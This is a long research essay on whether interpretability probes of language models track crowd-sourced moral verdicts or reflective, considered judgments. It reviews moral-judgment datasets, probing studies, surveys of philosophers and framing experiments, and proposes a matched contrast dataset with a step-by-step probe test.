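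The two groups' labels differed by 8% on average for clothing and by 20% for dogs. People who answered factual questions produced more violation labels than people who knew they were judging whether someone had broken a rule. Models trained on the factual labels also wrongly predicted violations more often.

A researcher might try to construct considered verdicts from facts by asking annotators whether a character made a promise and whether she kept it, then marking every broken promise as wrong. The method itself would probably make the labels harsher than people's direct judgments, even though it looks more careful than asking for a gut reaction. A probe that matched those labels might be tracking that harshness rather than reflection.

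Instructions also affect how much annotators agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two approaches to annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for people's own beliefs and treat disagreement as information, while in prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one set of guidelines and disagreement counts as error. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels about facts.) In an experiment with 200 Twitter posts, agreement measured by kappa was 0.20 among 20 annotators who gave their personal opinion about whether each post was hateful, and 0.78 among another 20 who applied detailed criteria.

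Only the descriptive approach can measure popular moral opinion. *Scruples* and the Moral Dilemma Dataset follow it, but ETHICS does so only partly. Its commonsense section relies on workers' intuitions, yet discards their disagreements as if they were mistakes in applying a set of rules.

Prescriptive labels can't replace reflective judgment, though. Annotators who follow the same guidelines agree because whoever wrote the guidelines has already decided what counts, so their labels record the writer's decision. High agreement under detailed instructions shows that the instructions were clear, but it is little evidence that people would still accept the verdicts after careful thought.

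### What probes trained on such labels have found

Of three recent probing studies, only *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) used crowd judgments from ETHICS. Xu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of the dataset's five parts in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy reached 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. The probes did not transfer well from one part to another. The deontology probe scored 67% on virtue items, and the commonsense probe scored 51% on justice, which is about chance.

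Xu and colleagues conclude that the models do not represent all of ethics on a single dimension of good and bad. That may be true, but the test is weaker than it looks because the five parts of ETHICS involve different tasks. The commonsense task is to judge whether the narrator did something clearly wrong, whereas the justice task is to judge whether someone's reason for treating another person differently is reasonable. A probe could fail to transfer between these tasks even if the model had a single concept of wrongness.

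Xu and colleagues later reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning, and the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones. The predictions therefore depended partly on the benchmark's wording. They also steered a model along the probe directions, which changed whether it preferred option A or option B but did not make it better at choosing the ethical answer.

Xu and colleagues also found that models answered less consistently when the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36 in three models. They did not control for how difficult the scenarios were, and the utilitarianism labels are about pleasantness, so the correlations don't establish that two moral theories compete inside the model. The study also can't distinguish popular opinion from reflective judgment, because every label comes from a crowd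 and most of the disputed cases had already been removed from ETHICS.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied moral topics instead of verdicts. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they computed difference-of-means directions in 14 models from four families, using about 200 one-sentence scenarios, most of them written by an AI model and checked by people. To check whether the directions matched how people write about morality, they used Reddit posts that human annotators had sorted by foundation, and kept only posts with a single, confident label.

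All 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations showed some separation. (A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be a chat assistant.) The separation was modest, even though Yu and colleagues chose the best layer in each case. The strongest base model had an average AUROC of 0.66, and the median for loyalty was 0.56. Steering had clearer effects. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation almost linearly on a moral questionnaire.

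This is good evidence that the directions affect a model's self-reported moral concerns. It does not show whose verdicts the model shares, because the labels contain no verdicts. Even a perfect authority direction would not show whether the model's judgment of a particular act of disobedience matches popular opinion or the judgment of more careful people.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses no human verdicts either. Its labels separate sentences on a moral theme from neutral ones. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generated the sentences from handwritten examples, and 32 pairs per theme served as training data. The study covers three models from one family, OLMo. It compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one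 another, compared with 0.013 for six directions built the same way for non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment. The moral themes therefore share something that the non-moral concepts do not, although this could be emotional charge rather than morality.

The same study trained probes on dilemmas that set two themes against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of the variance of each dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two component themes, and the two contributed almost equally. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model represents moral tension rather than a finished judgment. But the dilemma probes were trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, not to tell right actions from wrong ones, so the model could also have represented a finished judgment that the probes didn't detect.

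The study also rebuilt the six directions from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. The cosine between the old and new direction for the same theme was only 0.07 to 0.21. Some of that difference is noise, since each new direction rested on just five scenarios, but directions with the same name can still differ considerably when they are built from different datasets. This is a reason to be careful about applying any of these results to verdicts, where the labels themselves may express different concepts.

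### The same verdict for different reasons

People who agree on a label may have different reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each part, from people and seven language models. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. For the commonsense, deontology and justice parts, people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list that included harm, honesty and keeping promises.

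The three strongest models matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of items, about as often as the people agreed with one another. The models' reasons matched less well. On commonsense items, the overlap between the principles chosen by a person and by a model averaged 0.35, on a scale from 0 (no principles in common) to 1 (identical lists).

People also differ from each other in their reasons, with an overlap of only 0.42 between two people. So models agree with people about reasons somewhat less than people agree with each other, but much of the mismatch would remain even if a model answered like a typical person.

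The stronger evidence is that the models differ from people in a consistent direction. In one deontology item, a driver says he isn't supposed to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people said the theft was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models chose "morally wrong" as the reason. Across the deontology part, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, whereas models chose "morally wrong" more than half the time. Machidon and colleagues caution that these are stated reasons, which may differ from whatever caused a model's verdict.

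The label "unreasonable" fits both reasons, so a probe that detects relevance and a probe that detects anything shady would both classify the stolen car example correctly. They would give different results for a driver who has committed some other crime but has a good excuse for not paying, such as a prepaid pass. Similarly, the crowd may condemn an act because it is unusual, and a careful judge may condemn it because it hurts someone. Only a harmless but unusual act would show which feature a probe had learned.

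### What the crowd is good for

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) criticizes models that return a moral judgment on any situation described to them as a way of automating ethical decisions. A central worry is that predicting a verdict is different from reasoning towards one. For example, someone could predict a judge's rulings from the judge's mood without knowing any law.

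There is some evidence that models took this kind of shortcut. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a BERT model on the commonsense labels and tested it on a scenario in which a narrator advises a woman to be sterilized "to improve the gene pool". The model gave a 55% probability that this was clearly wrong when the woman was called Lauren and 46% when she was called Ruth. BERT is very weak by present standards, and current models are far less likely to change their judgment because of a name. But the paraphrase test by Xu and colleagues suggests that a probe can pick up superficial cues even in a much better model.

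Most makers of these datasets did not claim to teach machines to reason. Forbes and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right and wrong, and say that their rules do not prescribe anything. Lourie and colleagues argue that an AI system needs to anticipate the norms of the communities in which it operates. That seems right, since an assistant that helps someone write to a grieving colleague has to know what most people would find hurtful, whether or not a philosopher would defend every detail of those norms. For this purpose, popular opinion is the correct target, and a crowd is the natural source of labels, provided it resembles the people the system will serve.

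Crowd labels are also useful for studying reflective judgment. The popular verdict on theft, cruelty and broken promises is usually also the considered one, and the crowd can supply thousands of such items cheaply. A contrast dataset needs these agreement items to match against its divergence items, where the popular and considered verdicts differ. The divided votes recorded in *Scruples* and the Moral Dilemma Dataset can suggest where to look for divergence items, but not which verdict people would reach after careful thought.

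The problem with the labels is separate from the objection about reasoning. Even if a model reasoned as well as the best moral philosopher, a probe fitted to crowd labels could still read out the model's prediction of what the public would say. Having experts write the benchmark would help only if their verdicts differed from the crowd's on some items.

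## What can stand in for reflective moral judgment

A researcher who wants labels for reflective moral judgment can only collect considered verdicts that approximate it. She could ask moral philosophers, or ask ordinary people again after they have studied and discussed a question. She could also keep only the verdicts that people repeat when she changes the wording or order of the questions. These methods can give different labels for the same act.

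### What philosophers conclude

The PhilPapers Survey asks academic philosophers for their views on standard questions in their field. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 results, from 1,785 of the 7,685 people invited. On eating animals, 48.0% accepted or leaned toward the view that both meat and other animal products are permissible in ordinary circumstances. Another 26.5% would permit other animal products but not meat, and 18.4% would permit neither. In total, 44.9% rejected eating meat, as did 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong.

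The survey also included two famous dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Of the philosophers, 63.4% would switch the trolley and 13.3% would not. In the footbridge case, 22.0% would push the man and 56.0% would not. The rest gave other answers.

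*Moral judgments and intuitions*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a trolley study with thousands of participants, the vast majority of whom considered switching permissible and pushing impermissible. Philosophers look more divided in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, but it asked what one *ought* to do, and someone can think switching is permissible without thinking it is required. If a researcher labels each case by majority verdict, the public and philosophers agree on both.

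Eating meat is a better candidate for a divergence item. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in five US states. Respondents rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good. The rating was on the bad side of the scale for 60% of the ethicists, 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. By contrast, all but one of the 573 respondents gave stealing $1,000 from a host one of the three worst ratings.

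The 19% figure for professors in other departments is only a rough guide to popular opinion, because these professors are not a sample of the public. They are still a useful comparison because they resemble ethicists in education and occupation but have presumably spent less time on moral arguments. The average ratings were closer together than the percentages, at 4.0 for ethicists and 4.7 for the other professors, where 5 is neutral. Many ethicists thought eating meat was somewhat bad, but few thought it was terrible.

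This matters when someone turns the answers into a label. Most ethicists in the first survey rated eating meat as bad, while just under half of the normative ethicists in the second considered it impermissible. The surveys used different samples, eleven years apart, but their results need not conflict, since an act can be somewhat bad and still permissible. A researcher who has to label eating meat either "wrong" or "acceptable" could support either label with these figures. Philosophers and other people seem to differ most clearly on this issue.

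Schwitzgebel and Rust also asked what people ate, and 37% of ethicists, 33% of other philosophers and 45% of other professors reported eating mammal meat at their last evening meal. One hypothesis they considered was that people who reflect a lot adjust their opinions to excuse their behaviour, which would make ethicists poor sources of considered verdicts. The answers about meat do not fit this hypothesis. Of the ethicists, 60% called eating meat bad but only 27% said they ate none, so at least 33% condemned something they themselves did. Their verdict was not self-serving, though they may have given up little by reaching it.

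### Experts' reasons without their verdicts

A survey of this kind records conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected expert opinion about the reasoning instead. They recruited 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates, and gave them 1,000 dilemmas. Some were domestic, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. Others concerned AI systems, such as whether a research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

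For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted them from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list. An AI judge scores a model's reasoning against the resulting 23,018 criteria.

The criteria are designed to favour neither answer. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. This is good design for a test of reasoning, but it means the dataset contains no considered verdicts for a probe to match. A researcher could ask people to argue for their verdicts and keep the verdicts whose arguments score well, but on dilemmas like these she would keep well-argued verdicts on both sides.

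Chiu and colleagues concluded that language models were weak at connecting and weighing moral considerations. The 14 models they tested satisfied 27% to 65% of the criteria that tested this. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, replied that the test had underestimated the models. They asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the weighted content of the human lists, whereas the models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored 68% to 72%.

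Zhu and Lazar then examined the human criteria. Chiu and colleagues had told the experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whichever line of argument they followed. With the help of two AI models, Zhu and Lazar identified and rewrote the 44% of 11,450 criteria that broke this rule. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of that rise was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. The comparison of lists may also give a high score to any long list of sensible points. Four small models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, covered 81 to 86% of the human content, nearly as much as the strongest models. Even so, Zhu and Lazar make a good case that many of the criteria reflect one philosopher's preferred way of arguing, despite the use of a second reviewer.

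These results also bear on whether a probe could detect reflective judgment at all. Models that can list most of the considerations philosophers raise have at least some of the material for a reflective verdict. That does not settle whether they combine the material into a verdict, or whether a probe could read that verdict from a hidden state.

### How steady experts' verdicts are

If philosophers' moral verdicts are more considered than other people's, they should depend less on irrelevant details such as which case comes first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012) tested this by showing the same cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The table gives the share of each group that rated diverting the trolley and pushing the man as equally good or bad.

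| Group | Switching shown first | Pushing shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who see the pushing case first tend to condemn it and then judge switching more harshly to match. People who see switching first tend to accept it, but many still condemn pushing afterwards. This order effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else. Cases about moral luck, and about harming someone versus failing to help, gave similar results.

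The two researchers then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, the average rating for switching was 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations. A researcher who labelled the act by its average rating would get opposite labels from the two orders.

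Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read the options described by how many people would be saved, and others by how many would die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Since the versions were assigned at random, at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently had they read the other one.

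Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and then had to wait 15 seconds. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others. This short period of reflection changed people's opinions, since 39% of this group rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But it reduced neither the order effect nor the wording effect.

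Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected by the order of the cases. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the cases equally was 26% or 56%, depending on the order. This group was small, and the order effect among them was not reliably larger than among other philosophers, but the result gives no reason to think that specialists are unaffected.

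The order of the cases affected whether participants saw a difference between switching and pushing, but only 2% rated switching as worse. Experts' comparisons of two acts may therefore be more dependable as labels than their ratings of a single act.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested a wider set of five framing effects, which are changes in judgment caused by how a question is presented. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, which for some ended with "which will result in the five swimmers being saved" and for others ended with the fisherman being killed. The other scenarios included a version of the disease case, a question about how people group gains and losses, an irrelevant extra option, and a change in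 whether the participant or someone else acts.

Across all scenarios combined, framing affected both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect looked smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Horvath and Wiegmann tested each scenario separately, only the disease framing affected philosophers by a strict standard, while laypeople also responded to the shark framing. Wiegmann later said the shark result would not stay significant after a correction for testing several effects, though he expected it to replicate. The change of viewpoint had no clear effect on either group.

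Readers may wonder whether framing effects will replicate, since some other psychological findings did not. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) separates framing from priming, the supposed influence of subtle cues. Researchers once grouped the two together.

### What expertise may still be worth

Philosophers' standard reply to such experiments is the expertise defence. Lawyers and mathematicians judge questions in their own fields better than beginners do, and moral philosophers might too. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, say the defence needs to show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less open to irrelevant influences. Expert labels for a probe have to meet the same two conditions. If experts give the same verdicts as the crowd, there are no divergence items. If their verdicts differ but are just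 as open to irrelevant influences, there is little reason to call them more considered.

The experiments leave some room for the defence. Participants gave their ratings within a minute or two, whereas a philosopher's published position may have taken years and met many objections. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite evidence that philosophers do better than others on short problems with a tempting wrong answer, and that philosophy graduate students are unusually good at evaluating arguments. They say they would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic work on the trolley problem, to change her verdict with the order of the cases. But they found no level of expertise at which the order effect disappeared.

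Expertise in moral philosophy may therefore lie more in handling arguments than in reacting to cases. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, who widely agreed that they analyse moral problems better than other people but were more divided about whether they also judge them better. Most believed both, though members of a profession can be expected to think well of its skills. A dataset maker would do better to ask experts for argued verdicts, written with ample time and after seeing several versions of a case, than for quick ratings. The experiments don't show that such verdicts would be unstable.

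Philosophers' moral judgments also conflict. In the PhilPapers Survey, 37.0% of philosophers favoured virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results (some chose more than one). If 45% of philosophers reject eating meat, a random panel of five will have a majority against it about 41% of the time, so the panel's verdict would depend mostly on who was picked.

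Philosophers are also an unusual group. About two thirds of those in the survey were atheists, and Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that their questions lean towards English-language traditions. People who already worry about animals might also be more likely to study ethics, in which case reflection would explain little of the gap between ethicists and other professors. Bourget and Chalmers don't treat majority opinion among philosophers as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

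### Ordinary people before and after deliberation

Researchers can separate the effect of reflection from the effect of who was selected by following the same people as they deliberate, or by randomly assigning some people to deliberate. The deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, uses the first method. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and send the participants briefing materials that people on different sides have checked. Participants then discuss the issue in moderated small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the original questions again.

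A deliberative poll meets several of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, including knowledge of the facts and a hearing for both sides. In a British poll on crime in 1994, about 300 people met for a weekend in Manchester. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports that the share who thought imprisoning more offenders was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Later polls have added a control group that answers the questionnaires before and after the event without attending, since the news can also change opinions.

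The example also shows a limit of deliberative polling. Whether prison reduces crime is a factual question, and much of what participants learn at these events is factual. A moral verdict that changes because of new facts is still a good considered verdict. But deliberative polls mostly ask about public policy, and a weekend with several hundred people yields answers to only a few dozen questions, so the method could not be used to label a dataset the size of ETHICS.

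Students' opinions after a philosophy class are an easier stand-in to obtain. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,143 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes in discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Campus receipts suggested that their behavior changed too. The share of larger food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, while it stayed at 52% in the other group.

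A second study by the same researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), questioned students before and after teaching. Agreement rose from 37% to 54%, and also seeing a film with footage of factory farms made no detectable difference. This weakens the suspicion that disturbing images caused most of the increase.

These studies strengthen the case for using meat-eating as a divergence item. Researchers assigned the students to different topics, so a preference for ethics as a career cannot explain the difference between the groups. The students also moved in the direction in which ethicists differ from other professors. The share who condemned factory-farmed meat stayed below half in the first study but rose above half in the second. A label based on the majority view would therefore change only in the second study, so the size and direction of the shift are more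 informative than the final majority.

A shift after discussion can have causes other than careful thought. The students' main reading argued for vegetarianism, and a different article might have moved them the other way. They may have said what they thought their teachers wanted to hear, though that would not explain the receipts. Confident speakers can also sway the others. One way to check is to give separate groups different balanced materials and different moderators. If the groups move in the same direction, the arguments are probably responsible, but if each group follows its own materials, the researchers have measured persuasion rather than reflection.

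It is also unclear how long deliberation should last. Fifty minutes of discussion changed some students' minds, but a longer discussion might have changed some of them back. A verdict after deliberation is evidence about where reflection leads, and that evidence is stronger if people give the same verdict weeks later.

### Verdicts that survive a change of wording

A consistency test requires neither experts nor seminars. The researcher lists changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new wording, a different order or another person's viewpoint, and keeps a verdict only if people give it in every version. She discards the other verdicts because, as *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* argues, there are serious doubts about an intuition's reliability if it responds to factors that are clearly irrelevant to whether an act is permissible.

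Such a test measures how stable a verdict is and how well a set of verdicts fits together, which comes close to narrow reflective equilibrium. It has to use people's actual answers, because philosophers who said their opinions were stable were no less susceptible to order effects.

The test can show that a case has no shared reflective judgment to use as a label. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants saw a second case with the opposite wording, their choices between the safe option and the gamble moved closer to an even split. A careful dataset maker would leave such a case out, even if each wording alone produced a large majority.

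Consistency often determines how two verdicts must relate, but not what the verdicts should be. Suppose Anna and Beth each left a small child alone by a bath, and only Anna's child drowned. There are four ways to label the two women "wrong" or "acceptable". If luck should make no difference, both women must get the same label, which leaves two ways. The researcher needs a source other than consistency to decide whether that label should be "wrong" or "acceptable".

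A verdict can also be consistent and still be a prejudice. Someone may condemn a harmless but unusual custom in every wording, in every order, and from the viewpoint of every person involved. The test would record this as a considered verdict because it varies how the question is presented without introducing new facts or a good objection, either of which might change the verdict.

The wish to be consistent can even cause the problem the test is meant to detect. In the 2015 experiment, 45% of participants rated pushing and switching equally when pushing came first, compared with 24% when switching came first. Many people in the first group probably gave matching answers only because they carried their harsh verdict on pushing over to switching. To avoid this, researchers can ask about the versions on separate days or give each version to a different group. With separate groups, they can measure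 how the average answer changes but can only set limits on how many individuals would have changed their answer.

Someone must also decide which changes are irrelevant, and that is sometimes a moral question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman included a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor, so that nobody touches him. Participants rated it an average of 4.5 on the seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 for pushing. This gap is a bias if physical contact makes no moral difference, but otherwise it is a sign of good judgment that a test requiring equal verdicts would remove.

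Even a simple rewording may change what people understand. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option actually better in that wording. They doubt that this explains their results, because the effect was no smaller among experts familiar with the problem, who should have known that the numbers were exact. Still, a dataset maker should check that people take two versions to describe the same facts before treating different answers as inconsistent.

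A change of viewpoint needs similar care. People's judgment is suspect if they excuse an act when they imagine doing it themselves but condemn it in a stranger. But a parent may owe a child something that a stranger doesn't, so a change of viewpoint that also changes how the people are related can justify a different verdict.

For these reasons, consistency works better as a filter than as a source of labels. Researchers can use it to remove inconsistent verdicts given by experts or by people who have deliberated, but they have to collect those verdicts first.

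### Whether training data already contain considered judgments

AI companies already collect many human judgments after a model's initial training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on good answers that people selected or wrote. They also ask people to rank alternative answers, and train the model towards the kind people prefer. If these answers and rankings counted as considered judgments, there would be less need for philosophers or deliberative polls.

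Brophy proposed in 2025 that training a language model resembles wide reflective equilibrium. In this comparison, the raw text from initial training corresponds to people's first moral reactions, which are full of bias and contradiction. Curated examples and human rankings correspond to considered judgments because people have filtered them. Developers use written principles and background knowledge to test the result, and repeated rounds of training resemble the back-and-forth adjustment of judgments and principles.

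Carefully chosen examples probably contain less haste and malice than an average page of the internet. In constitutional AI, a technique Brophy discusses, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and raising objections is part of careful thought.

But a filter produces considered judgments only if it selects for qualities like those on Rawls's list. A person who ranks two chatbot answers is usually choosing the more helpful, accurate or polite one, and may not be judging the morality of any act. The ranking procedure does not require that person to hear objections or return to the question later. Brophy describes these data as including "initial, often unrefined, moral intuitions", which would still have to pass through the filter.

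Brophy also points out that reflective equilibrium aims to justify moral beliefs, while developers mainly want a model to behave safely and follow their rules. He adds that the principles in constitutional AI may be fixed, with the developers doing any reflection themselves. If so, the model's answers mostly record the developers' decisions, much as prescriptive labels record the decisions of whoever wrote the guidelines.

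The proposal is best understood as an analogy between two procedures, and Brophy does not compare their verdicts. A direct test would use acts that people are known to judge differently after careful thought, and check whether the rankings are closer to the earlier verdict or the later one. Brophy suggests bringing training closer to reflection, for example by having models with different moral outlooks debate a case or by prompting a model to revisit its earlier value judgments, but he calls these ideas preliminary.

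Until someone runs that test, a fine-tuned model's own answers are a poor source of considered verdicts. A probe trained on those answers would learn how the model was trained to respond, which could match popular opinion on some questions, reflective judgment on others, and a company's policy on the rest.

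## Building a contrast dataset and testing which verdict a probe follows

A researcher who has both crowd verdicts and considered verdicts on the same acts can train a probe on the acts where the two verdicts agree, then test which verdict it matches on the acts where they differ. However, a careless choice of acts can produce almost any result.

### Four kinds of item

Each item in a contrast dataset has two labels, so there are four possible combinations. The table gives an example of each, all about the treatment of animals.

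| | Considered verdict: wrong | Considered verdict: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowd verdict: wrong** | Kicking a dog for fun | Eating a deer that a car killed |
| **Crowd verdict: acceptable** | Eating factory-farmed pork | Taking a dog for a walk |

The dog items are agreement items, and the pork and deer items are divergence items. The studies of ethicists and students make pork a plausible candidate. The deer is only a guess. People might call the meal wrong out of disgust, then change their minds because nobody killed the animal for food. A dataset maker would have to collect both popular and reflective verdicts before using either item.

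She also needs equal numbers of the two kinds of divergence item. Suppose 150 of 200 items are like the pork and 50 are like the deer. A probe that returned "wrong" for every unfamiliar sentence would match the considered verdict on 75% of the items without detecting anything moral. With 100 of each kind, it would match on 50%.

Items like the pork are probably easier to find, because applied ethicists often argue that something people now accept is wrong. For the other kind, she could look at harmless acts that disgust or offend people. Accidents like Anna's may also qualify if people who compare her with Beth decide that neither mother did wrong.

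Labelling mistakes do more damage here than in an ordinary dataset. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are true divergence items, and each item's two labels are each wrong 5% of the time, independently. About 90 of the true divergence items will still have two different labels, but so will about 86 of the 900 agreement items, because one of their labels is wrong. Almost half of the apparent divergence items would be false, and a probe that followed popular opinion perfectly would appear to match the considered verdict on 24% of the apparent divergence items.

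The remedy is to collect both labels again from new people and keep only the items with the same pair of labels both times. In this example, about 81 real divergence items and 4 false ones would remain.

### What to match and what to vary

A probe can separate the two kinds of divergence item by any feature on which they differ, so the researcher has to match them on everything except the verdicts, starting with topic. If every item that the crowd accepts and careful judges reject is about meat, a probe that detects food could pass or fail the test for reasons unrelated to morality. Each topic should therefore have all four kinds of item, as in the table.

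Both divergence items are about eating and neither agreement item is, so a probe trained on the agreement items might learn to detect violence and then classify both meals as acceptable. Adding agreement items about food, such as stealing a neighbour's lunch, would help.

Length matters because models learn it easily. In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the researchers put all the labelling mistakes on the longest questions. The strong model started copying these mistakes much sooner than it did a weak model's ordinary mistakes, although the two sets of labels were equally accurate.

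Writing style can also reveal the answer. Philosophers' cases are often tidy and impersonal, while Reddit posts are chatty and defensive. If the divergence items come from philosophy papers and the agreement items from Reddit, the style changes along with the verdict. One writer should rewrite all the items in the same style, or each style should appear equally often in all four cells.

Academic philosophers' considered verdicts may often be more progressive than popular opinion, so a probe that detected progressive views would then appear to follow careful thought. To control for this, the researcher can ask conservative and liberal annotators to judge every item separately, record the gap between the two groups, and choose divergence items so that the considered verdict is the progressive one about half the time.

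The considered verdict should not always be the utilitarian one either, or a probe that tracked expected welfare would get a perfect score. The dataset needs some items where careful judges reject an act that does more good than harm, such as a comforting lie to someone who would have wanted the truth. The researcher should report results for these items separately.

She will not match everything perfectly. She can check the match by training a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of divergence item apart using only each item's length, style and political rating. If its accuracy is well above 50%, the dataset is not ready. Single words can also reveal the answer and need their own controls, such as Liga and colleagues' test of whether the word "morally" drives a model's response.

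### The test, step by step

The researcher writes down the whole procedure before she scores any divergence item:

1. Divide the topics into a training group and a test group, so that no topic appears in both.
2. Fit the probe to agreement items from the training topics. Use these items alone to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights.
3. Score agreement items from the test topics. If the probe does badly here, it has not learned a moral concept that carries over to new topics, and the rest of the test will be hard to interpret.
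4. Score the divergence items from the test topics, and report the share on which the probe matches the considered verdict.
5. Report that share separately for each kind of divergence item, and give the AUROC across both kinds.
6. Repeat the test with new samples of training items and new wordings of the prompt.

The fifth step can change how a result is interpreted. Suppose a probe matches the considered verdict on 90 of 100 items like the pork and on 30 of 100 items like the deer. Its overall score of 60% mostly reflects strictness rather than a modest preference for careful judgment, because the probe returned "wrong" for 160 of the 200 items, 90 like the pork and 70 like the deer. Only the gap between 90% and 70% suggests any sensitivity to the considered verdict.

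AUROC avoids this problem because it depends on the order of the scores, not on the threshold between "wrong" and "acceptable". On divergence items the two labels are always opposite, so an AUROC of 0.8 for the considered verdict means 0.2 for the crowd verdict.

For a difference-of-means probe, some algebra shows exactly what the test measures. Let m(W,A) be the average hidden state of items that the crowd calls wrong and careful judges call acceptable, and name the other three averages in the same way, with the crowd's verdict first. The average effect of the crowd verdict on the hidden state is

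c = ½[m(W,W) + m(W,A) − m(A,W) − m(A,A)]

and the average effect of the considered verdict is

r = ½[m(W,W) + m(A,W) − m(W,A) − m(A,A)].

Adding them gives c + r = m(W,W) − m(A,A), which is the direction that the probe learns from agreement items. Subtracting them gives c − r = m(W,A) − m(A,W), the difference between the two kinds of divergence item. The gap between the probe's average scores for those two kinds is therefore

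(c − r)·(c + r) = |c|² − |r|².

This resembles the earlier result a² − b² for two directions at right angles, but it holds at any angle, and the researcher can calculate it from the four averages. A positive gap means the probe follows the popular verdict on average, and a negative gap means it follows the considered one. Matching the cells matters because any difference in length or topic between them becomes part of c or r.

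A researcher who trains a probe on uncontroversial items, like most of those in ETHICS, can use this test to learn which verdict the probe will return on harder cases. She can't use it to learn whether a different probe could have found the other verdict in the same layer.

### How many items, and how many topics

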